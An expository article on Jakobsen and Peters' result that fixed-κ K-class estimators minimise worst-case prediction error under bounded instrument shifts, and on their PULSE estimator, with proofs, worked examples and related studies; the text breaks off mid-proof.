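# Jakobsen and Peters on the distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE estimator

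## What problem do instrumental variables, K-class estimators and anchor regression address?

In *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, Jakobsen and Peters connect K-class estimators with anchor regression. Econometricians devised the K-class family in the 1950s to measure causal effects, while anchor regression is a recent statistical method for prediction under changed conditions. Jakobsen and Peters prove that a K-class estimator with a fixed tuning parameter has the smallest worst-case prediction error over a set of outside disturbances of limited size. They also propose a new estimator of causal effects, PULSE (short for p-uncorrelated least squares estimator), which stays as close to ordinary least squares as a statistical test allows. The preprint dates from May 2020, and the final version appeared in *The Econometrics Journal* in 2022 (volume 25, issue 2,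 pages 404–432).

### Confounding

Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of schooling raises a person's wage. People who stay in school longer may differ from others in ways that no survey records, such as ability, and these differences may raise wages on their own. A hidden common cause of schooling and wages is a confounder, and economists call schooling endogenous when one is present. A regression of wages on schooling then mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of the confounder.

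The regression can still predict wages well, since ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficient with the smallest mean squared prediction error. A prediction of the wage of someone with sixteen years of schooling should reflect the advantages that usually accompany that much schooling. But the coefficient becomes misleading when a government adds a year to compulsory education, because the pupils then get the extra year without those advantages.

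A model with two equations puts numbers on this:

X = A + U_X and Y = X + U_Y.

X is the regressor and Y the outcome. The analyst observes A but not the disturbances U_X and U_Y. A, U_X and U_Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, and A is independent of both disturbances. The disturbances have covariance 0.5 because they share a hidden common cause. The true effect of X on Y is 1, meaning that an intervention that raises X by one unit raises Y by one unit.

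As the sample grows, the OLS coefficient tends to E[XY]/E[X²] = (2 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 1.25. This exceeds the causal coefficient of 1 by 0.25, which is the covariance between X and U_Y divided by the variance of X, and more data will not shrink the gap. The OLS coefficient still predicts Y better, with a mean squared prediction error of 0.875 against 1 for the causal coefficient, because a high X is evidence of a high U_X and so of a high U_Y.

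No analysis of X and Y alone can recover the effect of X on Y. Jakobsen's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Causality and Generalizability*, gives two linear models with a hidden variable that produce exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y, although the effect is 1 in one model and one half in the other. Distinguishing between them requires information beyond X and Y.

### Instruments and the two losses

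An instrument is an exogenous variable that moves X and has no connection with Y except through X. In the model, A is an instrument. David Card's 1995 study used whether a young man had lived near a college as an instrument for schooling. Researchers can check from the data that an instrument moves X, but they have to assume that it has no other connection with Y and defend that assumption with what they know about the world.

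Two-stage least squares (TSLS) regresses X on the instrument A, then regresses Y on the fitted values. The fitted values contain only the variation in X that comes from A, which the confounder does not affect. In the model, TSLS tends to E[AY]/E[AX] = 1/1 = 1, the true effect. In practice, OLS and TSLS estimates can differ a good deal. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, reanalyzes Card's data on 3,010 men, with college proximity and age as instruments. A year of schooling adds 0.073 to the log wage according to OLS and 0.145 according to TSLS.

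Both estimators minimise a loss. For a candidate coefficient γ the two losses are

ℓ_OLS(γ) = E[(Y − γX)²] and ℓ_IV(γ) = E[A(Y − γX)]² / E[A²].

The OLS loss is the mean squared prediction error. The TSLS loss is the mean square of the fitted values from regressing the residuals Y − γX on the instrument. It measures the part of the prediction error that the instrument can account for, and it is zero exactly when the residuals and the instrument are uncorrelated. With several instruments, the TSLS loss is E[A(Y − γ′X)]′ E[AA′]⁻¹ E[A(Y − γ′X)], and its sample version replaces the expectations with averages. In the two-equation model, the OLS loss is 1 − (γ − 1) + 2(γ − 1)², which is smallest at γ = 1.25, and the TSLS loss is (γ − 1)², which is smallest at γ = 1.

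The minimum of the sample TSLS loss depends on how many instruments there are relative to endogenous regressors. When the two numbers are equal (the just-identified case), some coefficient makes the loss zero. With more instruments than endogenous regressors (the over-identified case), usually no coefficient does, and the TSLS estimate is the coefficient that minimizes the loss. With fewer instruments (the under-identified case), a range of coefficients makes the loss zero, and the data cannot determine which of them is causal.

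### Weak instruments

The TSLS estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, but it can be very poor in a finite sample. Suppose that X = πA + U_X, where π is the strength of the instrument A. With one instrument, the TSLS estimate is the coefficient from regressing Y on A divided by the coefficient from regressing X on A. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, treat both estimated coefficients as normally distributed around their true values, which is a good approximation in large samples whatever the instrument's strength. If the instrument is weak, meaning that it explains little of the variation in X, the estimated denominator can be close to zero and have either sign. The TSLS estimate is then very large in magnitude and may have the wrong sign.

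This is also why TSLS has neither a mean nor a variance in the just-identified case. A normal density is positive at zero, so the chance that the denominator falls within a small distance t of zero is roughly proportional to t. The chance that the ratio exceeds a large number s therefore falls only like 1/s, too slowly for the mean to exist. This holds for strong instruments as well, but denominators close enough to zero to cause trouble are then too rare to matter in practice. When π = 0, the estimate follows a Cauchy distribution. In the two-equation model this distribution is centred at 1.5, the value OLS converges to when X no longer depends on A. Half of all estimates fall outside the range from 0.63 to 2.37, and a larger sample doesn't narrow that range.

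With normal errors, TSLS has finite moments up to the degree of over-identification, which is the number of surplus instruments. With a single endogenous regressor, its mean squared error is therefore finite only when there are at least three instruments. Even then, *AI in Econometric Theory* (Andrews and Mikusheva, 2026) gives explicit estimators with a smaller mean squared error than TSLS at every value of the true coefficients, using a proof that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found. These estimators move TSLS toward a bounded quantity when the estimated first stage is close to zero. Under constant error variance, that quantity is the value OLS tends to when instruments are weak. The setting is idealised, with normal estimates and known covariances, and the gains average below 0.1% at coefficients taken from published studies. The direction of the correction, toward least squares, still carries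 over.

Researchers usually measure instrument strength with the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments are related to X. In the two-equation model with adjustable π, its expected value is about 1 + nπ² for a sample of size n. With 100 observations, this is 101 at π = 1 and 10 at π = 0.3. The customary threshold of 10 goes back to a 1997 paper by Douglas Staiger and James Stock. Londschien explains that, with one instrument and one endogenous regressor, an expected F of at least 10 ensures that a nominal 95% confidence interval covers the true value at least 85% of the time. Applied researchers often use the same threshold with several instruments, where that calculation does not apply.

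Angrist and Kolesár think the rule does harm, because discarding estimates whose F falls short is a form of selection that distorts the distribution of the remaining estimates. They also find that just-identified intervals are more reliable than their reputation suggests, because the standard error grows as the instrument weakens. The usual 5% test does not over-reject at any instrument strength if the correlation between the two disturbances is below 0.565 in absolute value. The correlation in the two-equation model is 0.5, so it meets this condition. But a valid interval can be too wide to be useful, and its midpoint is still a highly variable estimate. Jakobsen and Peters mainly want better point estimates, which they compare by mean squared error, and weak instruments remain a serious problem for TSLS by that measure.

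### The K-class

One response is to give up a little of TSLS's large-sample correctness in exchange for some of the steadiness of OLS. The K-class does this with a single number κ. Write Z for the matrix of regressors, which may include exogenous variables that act on Y directly, and P for the matrix that turns any variable into its fitted values from a regression on all the exogenous variables. The K-class estimator is

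α̂(κ) = (Z′WZ)⁻¹ Z′WY, with W = (1 − κ)I + κP.

The weighting matrix W is the identity at κ = 0, which gives OLS, and P at κ = 1, which gives TSLS. Jakobsen and Peters show that for κ below 1 the K-class estimate minimises ℓ_OLS + λℓ_IV, where ℓ_IV is the TSLS loss and λ = κ/(1 − κ). As κ rises from 0 towards 1, λ rises from 0 towards infinity. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses does not generally give the same weighted average of the OLS and TSLS estimates. In the two-equation model, κ = 0.5 weights the losses equally and the estimator tends to about 1.17, while the midpoint between the OLS and TSLS values is 1.125.

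Limited information maximum likelihood (LIML) is the oldest K-class estimator other than OLS, and it predates the definition of the class. Anderson and Rubin (1949) developed it in *Estimation of the Parameters of a Single Equation in a Complete System* to estimate one equation of a larger system when some of that equation's coefficients are known to be zero and the disturbances are normal. LIML chooses the coefficients that minimize the residual variation explained by the instruments relative to the variation they leave unexplained. In 1958, Henri Theil introduced the K-class, which put OLS, TSLS and LIML under one formula. Nagar (1959), in *The Bias and Moment Matrix of the General k-Class Estimators*, studied how members of the class behave in small samples. He found one that is unbiased to the order of his approximation and another with the smallest second moment around the true value.

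LIML uses a κ computed from the data, which is always at least 1. In the just-identified case, κ equals 1 and LIML coincides with TSLS. Otherwise, TSLS usually lies between OLS and LIML, so LIML offsets the bias toward OLS that TSLS has with many weak instruments. For example, on Card's data Londschien gets 0.145 from TSLS and 0.172 from LIML. However, LIML has no finite moments, regardless of the number of instruments.

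Wayne Fuller fixed this in 1977 by subtracting a small amount from LIML's κ, equal to a constant divided by the difference between the sample size and the number of instruments. The Fuller estimators have finite moments as long as the disturbances do. With the constant set to 1, the estimator is nearly unbiased. With the constant set to 4, according to Londschien, it has the smallest mean squared error in the K-class when instruments are weak, which makes Fuller(4) the natural benchmark for new estimators such as PULSE.

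With instruments of fixed strength, a K-class estimator is consistent for the causal effect if κ tends to 1 in probability as the sample grows. It also has the same normal limit as TSLS if √n(κ − 1) tends to 0. The second condition is needed because the bias must vanish faster than the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, if it is not to affect the limiting distribution. In the two-equation model, the large-sample bias at a given κ is (1 − κ)/(2(2 − κ)), or roughly (1 − κ)/2 for κ near 1. LIML and Fuller meet both conditions, since their κ differs from 1 by something of order 1/n. A κ fixed at 0.5 meets neither, and the resulting estimator has little to recommend it as an estimate of a causal effect. Whether it might be useful for something else is an old question in econometrics, and the robustness theorem of Jakobsen and Peters gives one answer.

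### Interventions and anchor regression

That answer concerns prediction after something has changed, so it needs an account of what changes and what does not. Structural equations supply one. In a structural equation the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and the equation goes on holding when someone interferes elsewhere in the system. Jakobsen and Peters work with linear systems of the form

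(Y, X, H) = B(Y, X, H) + MA + ε,

where H stands for hidden variables, ε for noise that is independent of A, and B and M for matrices of fixed coefficients. The equations may form loops, so that X affects Y and Y affects X.

The intervention do(A := v) replaces A with a new variable v, which is either constant or random with its own distribution. The matrices B and M and the noise distribution do not change. In the two-equation model, do(A := 3) gives X = 3 + U_X and leaves Y = X + U_Y unchanged. The means of X and Y both rise from 0 to 3, while the effect of X on Y is still 1 and the disturbances still have covariance 0.5. Predicting Y with the causal coefficient gives the error U_Y, whose mean square is 1 for any v. With the OLS coefficient of 1.25, the mean squared error rises from 0.875 to 1.375 under do(A := 3).

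The causal coefficient is therefore the safe choice against very large shifts, and OLS the best one when nothing changes. Most real changes are somewhere in between. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed with that middle ground in mind, picks the coefficient that minimises

ℓ_OLS(γ) + λℓ_IV(γ)

for a λ that the analyst sets in advance. (Their own notation puts a weight of 1 + λ on the part of the residual that A explains and a weight of 1 on the rest, which comes to the same thing.) They illustrate it with a model in which the causal effect is again 1 and OLS tends to about 1.66, and then shift X by 1.8. Their equations imply a mean squared error of 5 for the causal coefficient and about 4.66 for OLS. A coefficient near 1.38, which anchor regression reaches with a moderate λ, brings the error down to about 4.24.

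Anchor regression aims to predict well under shifts of this kind, not to estimate the causal effect. A is therefore called an anchor and has to meet weaker conditions. It must be exogenous, but it may act directly on Y or on the hidden variables, either of which would disqualify it as an instrument. An anchor could be the laboratory batch or time period that an observation comes from. If the anchor acts directly on Y, there may be no λ that gives the causal coefficient, but the protection against shifts remains. When no exogenous variable appears among the regressors, a K-class estimator minimises the same loss as anchor regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Jakobsen with noticing this.

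## Why does a K-class estimator predict well when the instruments shift by a limited amount?

In large samples, a K-class estimator with a fixed κ between 0 and 1 gives the coefficient that least squares would give if the exogenous variables A varied more than they do in the training data. At κ = 3/4, it gives the least-squares coefficient we would get if the values of A were doubled. A predictor fitted to more variation in A predicts better when A does vary more. Jakobsen and Peters prove a precise version of this in a few lines of algebra.

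### One estimator under two names

The formulas show why anchor regression and the K-class coincide when no exogenous variable is a regressor. The anchor regression estimate is

γ̂(λ) = (X′(I + λP)X)⁻¹X′(I + λP)Y,

and the K-class formula has (1 − κ)I + κP in place of I + λP. Dividing that matrix by 1 − κ turns it into I + [κ/(1 − κ)]P. The division does not change the estimate, because the factor cancels between the inverted part and the rest. So the two estimators are equal when λ = κ/(1 − κ), or equivalently when κ = λ/(1 + λ).

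Londschien remarks that Rothenhäusler and colleagues were unaware of K-class estimators when they proposed anchor regression. The penalised form predates anchor regression, and Jakobsen and Peters trace it to a 1977 paper by McDonald, which built on work by Basmann from 1960. McDonald's version covers only the coefficients on the endogenous regressors, and Jakobsen and Peters extend it to include the coefficients on any exogenous regressors.

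The extension matters because economists usually include exogenous regressors. In Card's wage data, for example, the wage equation includes indicators for region and family background as well as schooling. Anchor regression leaves such variables out of the predictor, so its original robustness theorem does not apply. When an included variable shifts, both the prediction and the outcome change, and a proof has to account for both changes.

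In the extreme case where every exogenous variable is a regressor, the OLS residuals are uncorrelated with all of A. The TSLS loss is then zero at the OLS coefficient, so OLS minimises both losses and every κ below 1 gives the same estimate. The choice of κ therefore makes a difference only when the predictor omits some exogenous variables.

### The theorem

Let Z now stand for the vector of regressors, endogenous and exogenous, and α for a vector of coefficients on them. Theorem 2.1 of Jakobsen and Peters holds for any fixed κ from 0 up to but not including 1. In the population, the K-class coefficient is the α that minimises

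sup over v in C(κ) of E^do(A:=v)[(Y − α′Z)²],

where C(κ) is the set of all v with Cov(v, ε) = 0 and E[vv′] ⪯ E[AA′]/(1 − κ).

The matrix inequality requires that, for every weighted combination of the exogenous variables, the mean square after the shift is at most 1/(1 − κ) times its value in the training data. This limit is twice the training value at κ = 0.5, four times at κ = 0.75 and ten times at κ = 0.9. The shift v can be a constant or a random variable.

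The limit is relative to the training data, so the estimator protects against larger shifts in some directions than in others. C(κ) includes only small shifts in an exogenous variable that hardly moved in training, and it excludes shifts that move two variables far apart if they always rose and fell together. The guarantee is also for large samples. The estimate converges to the minimising coefficient as the sample grows, but it may be noticeably different in a small sample.

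### The proof

Take any coefficient vector α and write R = Y − α′Z for the prediction error. The structural equations are linear, so solving them expresses Y and X as a linear function of A plus a linear function of the noise ε. The prediction error then has the same form,

R = ξ′A + w′ε.

The vectors ξ and w depend on α and on the fixed matrices B and M, but not on the distribution of A. After the intervention do(A := v), the error is ξ′v + w′ε with the same ξ and w. Because v is uncorrelated with ε, and ε has mean zero, the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

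E[R²] = E[(ξ′v)²] + E[(w′ε)²].

A shift in A affects only the first term. We can find the second, the noise term, by setting v equal to A, which recovers the training data and makes the total equal to the OLS loss. The first term is then the mean square of ξ′A, the part of the error that a regression on A would predict, so it equals the TSLS loss. The noise term is therefore the difference, ℓ_OLS − ℓ_IV.

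It remains to find the worst shift. By the definition of C(κ),

E[(ξ′v)²] = ξ′E[vv′]ξ ≤ ξ′E[AA′]ξ/(1 − κ) = ℓ_IV/(1 − κ),

and the shift v = A/√(1 − κ) reaches this limit. The worst-case error is therefore

ℓ_OLS − ℓ_IV + ℓ_IV/(1 − κ) = ℓ_OLS + [κ/(1 − κ)]ℓ_IV,

which is the K-class objective. Minimising one is the same as minimising the other, and that proves the theorem.

The same shift, A/√(1 − κ), is worst for every α. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as running ordinary least squares in a population where the exogenous variables are multiplied by 1/√(1 − κ), which is 2 at κ = 3/4.

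### A worked example

In the two-equation model with X = A + U_X and Y = X + U_Y, doubling A raises E[X²] from 2 to 5 and E[XY] from 2.5 to 5.5. The K-class coefficient at κ = 3/4 is therefore 5.5/5 = 1.1, between the OLS value of 1.25 and the TSLS value of 1.

With coefficient g, the prediction error is (1 − g)A + (1 − g)U_X + U_Y. If someone can set A to any fixed value between −x and x, the worst-case mean squared error is

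x²(1 − g)² + g² + 3(1 − g).

| Largest shift x | OLS (g = 1.25) | κ = 3/4 (g = 1.1) | TSLS (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8125 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0625 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8125 | 1.07 | 1 |

At x = 2, the limit that corresponds to κ = 3/4, no coefficient does better than 1.1, which beats the causal coefficient by 5% and OLS by about 11%. It also beats both for every x from about 1.36 to 3 (Jakobsen and Peters give 1.37 for the lower end).

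To check how far this holds in finite samples, Jakobsen and Peters drew 50 samples of 2,000 observations from the model. For each sample, they estimated the coefficient at κ = 0, 3/4 and 1 and used the formula to compute each estimate's worst-case error. The κ = 3/4 estimate had the smallest worst-case error at x = 2 in all 50 samples.

The range of x over which it beat both rivals ran from 1.27 to 2.15 in the sample where it was shortest, and from 1.46 to 5.54 where it was longest. The upper end varies so much because it equals √(1/s − 1), where s is the sum of the amounts by which the κ = 3/4 and TSLS estimates exceed 1. In the population s is 0.1 and the upper end is 3, but if sampling error lowers s to 0.03, the upper end rises to 5.7. The median length of the range was 0.82 with 50 observations, 1.44 with 500, and 1.63 with 10,000, which is about the same as in the population. The errors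 come from a formula that assumes the model is right, so the exercise checks only the effect of sampling error.

### Invalid instruments and unidentified effects

The proof requires the system to be linear and A to be independent of the noise ε, but it doesn't require A to affect Y only through X. The theorem therefore still holds under three mistakes that Jakobsen and Peters list: leaving out an endogenous variable that affects Y, leaving out an exogenous variable that affects Y, and overlooking a hidden variable through which the instruments affect Y. Any of these can make the instruments invalid, and TSLS then generally converges to the wrong value for the causal effect.

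Suppose that A also lowers Y directly, so that Y = X − A + U_Y. The effect of X on Y is still 1, but TSLS now converges to 0, OLS to 0.75 and the K-class estimator with κ = 3/4 to 0.3. Only OLS is perhaps close to 1, and that is luck. Yet for shifts up to x = 2, the K-class coefficient has the smallest worst-case error, 2.55, against 3 for TSLS and 3.56 for OLS. The causal coefficient has the largest, 5, because a predictor that uses only X and its causal effect leaves out A's direct effect on Y.

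The causal effect does not have to be identified either. For κ below 1, the K-class objective always includes some of the OLS loss, which has a unique minimum even in the under-identified case, as long as no regressor is an exact linear combination of the others. The best predictor for a given set of shifts is therefore still well defined.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof relies heavily on linearity, which lets the term ξ′A describe values of A much larger than those seen in training. If living near a college raises schooling only up to some point, for example, a model fitted to moderate differences in distance may not hold for large ones.

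The shift must also act only through A. Suppose that in the two-equation model the distribution of A stays the same but the covariance of the disturbances changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The error of the κ = 3/4 coefficient rises to 1.12, above its supposed worst case of 0.95, and the error of OLS rises to 1.375. The causal coefficient still has an error of 1, because it protects against a change in the confounding, unlike a K-class coefficient with κ below 1.

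If the analyst knows that the instruments' mean squares will grow by at most a factor m, the right choice is κ = 1 − 1/m. But m depends on future data, so it can't be determined from the training data alone. If the analyst sets m too low, the predictor may do poorly under larger shifts, as the table shows at x = 4. Setting it too high makes predictions less accurate than they could be under the shifts that actually occur.

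Even with the right bound, the K-class coefficient minimizes only the worst-case prediction error. OLS can predict better at particular shifts inside the set, and in the example it does so whenever A ends up within about 1.36 of zero. An analyst who expects mostly small shifts and cares about average error might reasonably prefer OLS.

The theorem requires κ to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover LIML, the Fuller estimators or PULSE, which compute κ from the data. When LIML's κ exceeds 1, the bound 1/(1 − κ) is negative, and no shift can satisfy it. When these estimators converge to the causal coefficient, a guarantee for limited shifts would add little, because that coefficient already protects against shifts in A of any size.

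### Robustness without giving up the causal effect

With a fixed κ below 1, a K-class estimator predicts robustly but doesn't estimate the causal effect consistently. Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, try to avoid this trade-off. They cite the K-class result as an example of optimising against a worst case and raise general difficulties with that approach. If the set of distributions considered is too large, the estimator is too cautious. The set also usually has to shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows for the estimator to converge to the true value, even though more data doesn't remove doubts about whether an instrument is valid.

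Their own estimator, DRIVE, starts by regressing both Y and X on the instruments and keeping the fitted values. It then considers every distribution within a certain distance of the distribution of those fitted values, and picks the coefficient with the smallest worst-case squared error. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Qu and Kwon prove that this is the same as minimising

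√ℓ_IV(β) + √(ρ(‖β‖² + 1)),

where ρ sets the size of the set.

The square roots in DRIVE's objective keep its minimum at the causal coefficient when ρ is small. In the two-equation model, the objective is |g − 1| + √(ρ(g² + 1)) in large samples. The first term has a kink at the causal coefficient, g = 1, where its slope changes from −1 to 1. The second term has slope √(ρ/2) at that point, which is too small to move the minimum until ρ exceeds 2. At ρ = 5, the minimum is at 0.5. The TSLS loss in the K-class objective is (g − 1)², which is flat at g = 1, so even a little weight on the OLS loss moves the minimum away. More generally, when the instruments are valid, DRIVE is consistent if ρ stays below a limit that rises with the strength of the instruments.

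Qu and Kwon tested DRIVE on simulated data with 2,000 observations, 500 repetitions and a true effect of 1. With a valid instrument, the mean squared error was 0.03 for both DRIVE and TSLS and 0.19 for anchor regression, which is not designed to estimate the causal effect. When they gave the instrument a direct effect of 0.4 on Y and made it depend on the confounder with a coefficient of 0.4, the errors were 0.07 for DRIVE, 0.25 for TSLS and 0.24 for anchor regression. But the penalty in DRIVE always pulls estimates toward zero, and the reported settings use only direct effects of zero or more. DRIVE may well do worse when an invalid instrument already biases TSLS toward zero.

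They also used Card's data to predict wages in one group of American regions from another. After training on the three regions with the least schooling, DRIVE had a mean squared error of 0.364 in the three with the most, compared with 0.444 for OLS and 0.537 for TSLS. DRIVE did worse than OLS when trained on the three most educated regions and tested on the middle three, with an error of 0.364 compared with 0.328. In all nine splits, anchor regression came within 0.001 of OLS. A likely reason is that the regions differ in ways the instruments do not capture, in which case the theorem of Jakobsen and Peters gives no guarantee.

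### Anchor regression on hospital data

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on real shifts in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They collected records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine level, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They trained on some databases and tested on others.

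The anchor was the identity of the database, so the TSLS loss measures how much the average residual differs between databases. Penalising it favours predictors whose average errors are similar across databases. In theory, this protects predictions at a new hospital that differs from the training hospitals in the same ways they differ from one another, but to a greater degree.

Linear anchor regression reduced the mean squared error by about 1% to 3% for an Austrian database and two Chinese ones, including a children's hospital, and by less for two American databases. A version built on decision trees, which has no comparable robustness theorem, reduced it by about 3% at the children's hospital and about 1% at four other targets. These reductions are for favourable values of the penalty, and the methods did not reduce the error everywhere.

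To judge whether a 1% gain matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the target hospital a purely local model would need to do equally well. For several targets, the best penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, though, a local model needed data from fewer than 100 patients to match the anchor models. Robustness to shifts matters much less if a hospital can collect that much data of its own.

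The theory implies that the noise is the same in every hospital, so the largest errors should occur where the shift is largest. In the study's data, prediction was simply harder in some hospitals than in others, and these differences were much larger than the gains from anchor regression. Performance still improved when the researchers used diagnosis codes as anchors, even though these codes are not exogenous, because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay. The theorem gives no reason to expect that improvement, so one should be careful about relying on it elsewhere.

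Choosing the penalty proved difficult. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the penalty with the smallest average error on the databases left out. This typically gave a value equivalent to a κ between 0 and 3/4, which they judge reasonable for hospitals like those in the training data but too low for the three most unusual databases. The best anchor penalty was also about a tenth as large when they shrank the coefficients ten times as much by conventional means. So even an analyst who could guess the size of the coming shift well could not choose κ from the theorem alone.

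## How does PULSE choose between least squares and two-stage least squares?

The robustness theorem leaves the choice of κ to the analyst. PULSE sets κ with a statistical test of whether the residuals are correlated with the instruments. PULSE is the coefficient with the smallest mean squared prediction error among those that pass the test. If OLS passes, PULSE is OLS. Otherwise, PULSE moves from OLS towards TSLS and stops at the first coefficient that passes.

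### The test

For a candidate coefficient vector α, the null hypothesis is that the residual Y − α′Z is uncorrelated with every exogenous variable. The test statistic is

T(α) = n × ℓ_IV(α)/ℓ_OLS(α),

where n is the sample size and both losses are sample versions. The ratio is the share of the squared residuals that a regression on the exogenous variables explains. If the hypothesis is true, T has a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with q degrees of freedom for q exogenous variables. If it is false, T grows without limit as the sample grows. Write Q for the chi-squared quantile at level 1 − p_min. The PULSE estimate is the α that minimises

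ℓ_OLS(α) subject to T(α) ≤ Q.

Jakobsen and Peters usually set p_min to 0.05, which makes the threshold Q equal to 3.84 for q = 1, 5.99 for q = 2 and 7.81 for q = 3. Exogenous variables that are also regressors are included in q. In their real-data examples, q also includes the intercept, so a model with one instrument and no controls has a threshold of 5.99.

The hypothesis is only that the residual is uncorrelated with A, so the residual's variance could still depend on A. The paper's linear assumptions rule this out. In the linear model the prediction error is ξ′A + w′ε, and if the instruments are valid, zero correlation with A forces ξ to be zero. This leaves only w′ε, which is independent of A. The chi-squared threshold relies on that independence. If wages vary more among men who grew up near a college, for example, the test may reject the true coefficient more or less often than 5%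 of the time.

The test is a close relative of the Anderson-Rubin test, whose statistic is

AR(α) = [(n − q)/q] × ℓ_IV(α)/(ℓ_OLS(α) − ℓ_IV(α)).

T and the Anderson-Rubin statistic both rise with the ratio of the two losses, so they rank coefficients identically, and the tests differ only in their cutoff for that ratio. Replacing the factor n in T with n − q + Q gives exactly the large-sample version of the Anderson-Rubin test. With 100 observations and one instrument, that changes the factor from 100 to 102.84.

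At the true coefficient, the residual equals the disturbance U_Y regardless of instrument strength. Weak instruments therefore don't change the test's level, but they reduce its power to reject wrong coefficients. When the instruments are valid and identify the effect, the accepted coefficients form a 95% confidence region for the causal coefficient, and the PULSE estimate is the coefficient in that region that predicts best.

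### Why the problem can be solved

Minimising the OLS loss over the accepted coefficients looks difficult, because the accepted set can consist of separate pieces. For example, in the two-equation model with a weak instrument, X = 0.2A + U_X, and 90 observations whose sample moments equal the population values, the test rejects coefficients between about 2.1 and 9.6 and accepts all others. With several regressors the set can have a more complicated shape, and standard methods for convex problems do not apply.

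Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution is nevertheless unique and belongs to the K-class. Suppose that the test rejects OLS and that T is strictly below Q at the TSLS estimate, and let α̂ be a solution. Then T(α̂) must equal Q. If it were smaller, a short step from α̂ could lower the OLS loss and still pass the test.

Suppose that some other coefficient had a lower OLS loss than α̂ and a TSLS loss no higher. On the straight line from that coefficient to the TSLS estimate, the OLS loss must at some point reach its value at α̂, because TSLS passes the test and so cannot have a lower OLS loss than α̂. The TSLS loss falls along the line, so T would be below Q at that point. The point would then be a solution, but no solution can have T below Q.

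So α̂ has the smallest OLS loss among all coefficients whose TSLS loss is at most ℓ_IV(α̂). This minimisation problem is convex, and its solution α̂ also minimises ℓ_OLS + λℓ_IV for some λ, so α̂ is a K-class estimate.

The remaining task is to find λ, and here it helps that T falls steadily as λ grows. Take λ₁ < λ₂, and write O₁ and V₁ for the OLS and TSLS losses of the estimate at λ₁, and O₂ and V₂ for those at λ₂. Each estimate minimises its own objective, so

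O₁ + λ₁V₁ ≤ O₂ + λ₁V₂ and O₂ + λ₂V₂ ≤ O₁ + λ₂V₁.

Adding the inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(V₂ − V₁) ≤ 0, so V₂ ≤ V₁. The first inequality then gives O₁ ≤ O₂. As λ grows, the numerator of T falls and the denominator rises, so T falls. PULSE is therefore the K-class estimate with the smallest λ that passes the test.

### The algorithm and its two warnings

No closed formula for this λ is known, but a computer can find it to any precision. The full procedure, which Jakobsen and Peters call PULSE+, has three steps:

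1. Compute T at the TSLS estimate. If it is Q or more, print a warning and return a fallback estimator that is consistent for the causal effect, such as TSLS, LIML or Fuller(4).
2. Otherwise compute T at the OLS estimate. If it is Q or less, print a warning and return OLS.
3. Otherwise find the smallest accepted λ by binary search and return the K-class estimate at that value.

The search starts at λ = 2. If the test rejects the resulting estimate, the search squares λ repeatedly, to 4, 16, 256 and so on, until the test accepts. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last rejected value and the accepted one until the interval is short enough, and returns the upper end. For example, if the right value is 6.29, the search rejects 2 and 4, accepts 16, and then tries 10, 7, 5.5 and 6.25.

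The warning about TSLS can appear only in the over-identified case, because otherwise some coefficient makes the TSLS loss zero. It suggests that the model is wrong, perhaps because an instrument is invalid or the true relationship is not linear. T at the TSLS estimate is the Sargan statistic, which economists use to check whether different instruments imply the same coefficients. PULSE+ uses a more lenient threshold than the Sargan test. With two strong instruments, one regressor and no other exogenous variables, the Sargan test rejects above 3.84, while PULSE+ gives a warning only above 5.99, which happens in about 1.4% of large samples when the model is right. A warning is therefore a good reason to doubt the model, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the instruments are valid.

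Londschien shows that LIML minimises the Anderson-Rubin statistic. LIML therefore also minimises T, so it can pass the test when TSLS fails. In that case, no K-class estimate with κ below 1 passes, and PULSE+ returns the fallback.

The warning about OLS is harder to interpret, because OLS may pass the test when there is little confounding or when the data contain too little information to detect it. In the two-equation model with X = πA + U_X and moments at their population values, the test first rejects OLS at 54 observations when π = 1, at 157 when π = 0.3 and at 1,180 when π = 0.1. Yet the bias of OLS is largest at π = 0.1, at almost 0.5. Adding instruments that explain little of X makes confounding harder to detect, because they raise the threshold without adding much to T.

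### The estimate at different sample sizes

With π = 1, the ratio of the TSLS loss to the OLS loss at the OLS value of 1.25 is 0.0625/0.875, or 1/14, so T is n/14. When OLS fails, PULSE is the solution g of

n(g − 1)² = 3.84 × [1 − (g − 1) + 2(g − 1)²]

that lies between 1 and 1.25. The table again assumes that the sample moments equal their population values.

| Observations | T at OLS | PULSE estimate | κ |
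|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.57 | 1.25 (OLS) | 0 |
| 100 | 7.14 | 1.184 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 71.4 | 1.060 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 714 | 1.019 | 0.96 |

At n = 100 the test accepts every coefficient from 0.774 to 1.184, and PULSE selects 1.184 because it is the accepted value closest to the OLS estimate. This example puts PULSE at a disadvantage, because the instrument is strong and the confounding considerable, which leaves little reason to move away from TSLS. At n = 50 the PULSE estimate is off by 0.25, while the standard error of TSLS is only about 0.14.

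### Consistency

Jakobsen and Peters prove that PULSE+ converges to the causal coefficient as the sample grows, for any fixed p_min. The theorem covers the just-identified and over-identified cases. It requires a consistent fallback and valid instruments that are sufficiently related to the regressors.

The idea of the proof is short. If PULSE passes the test, its TSLS loss is at most Q/n times its OLS loss. Its OLS loss is in turn no larger than that of TSLS, because the OLS loss rises with λ and TSLS is the limit as λ goes to infinity. Hence

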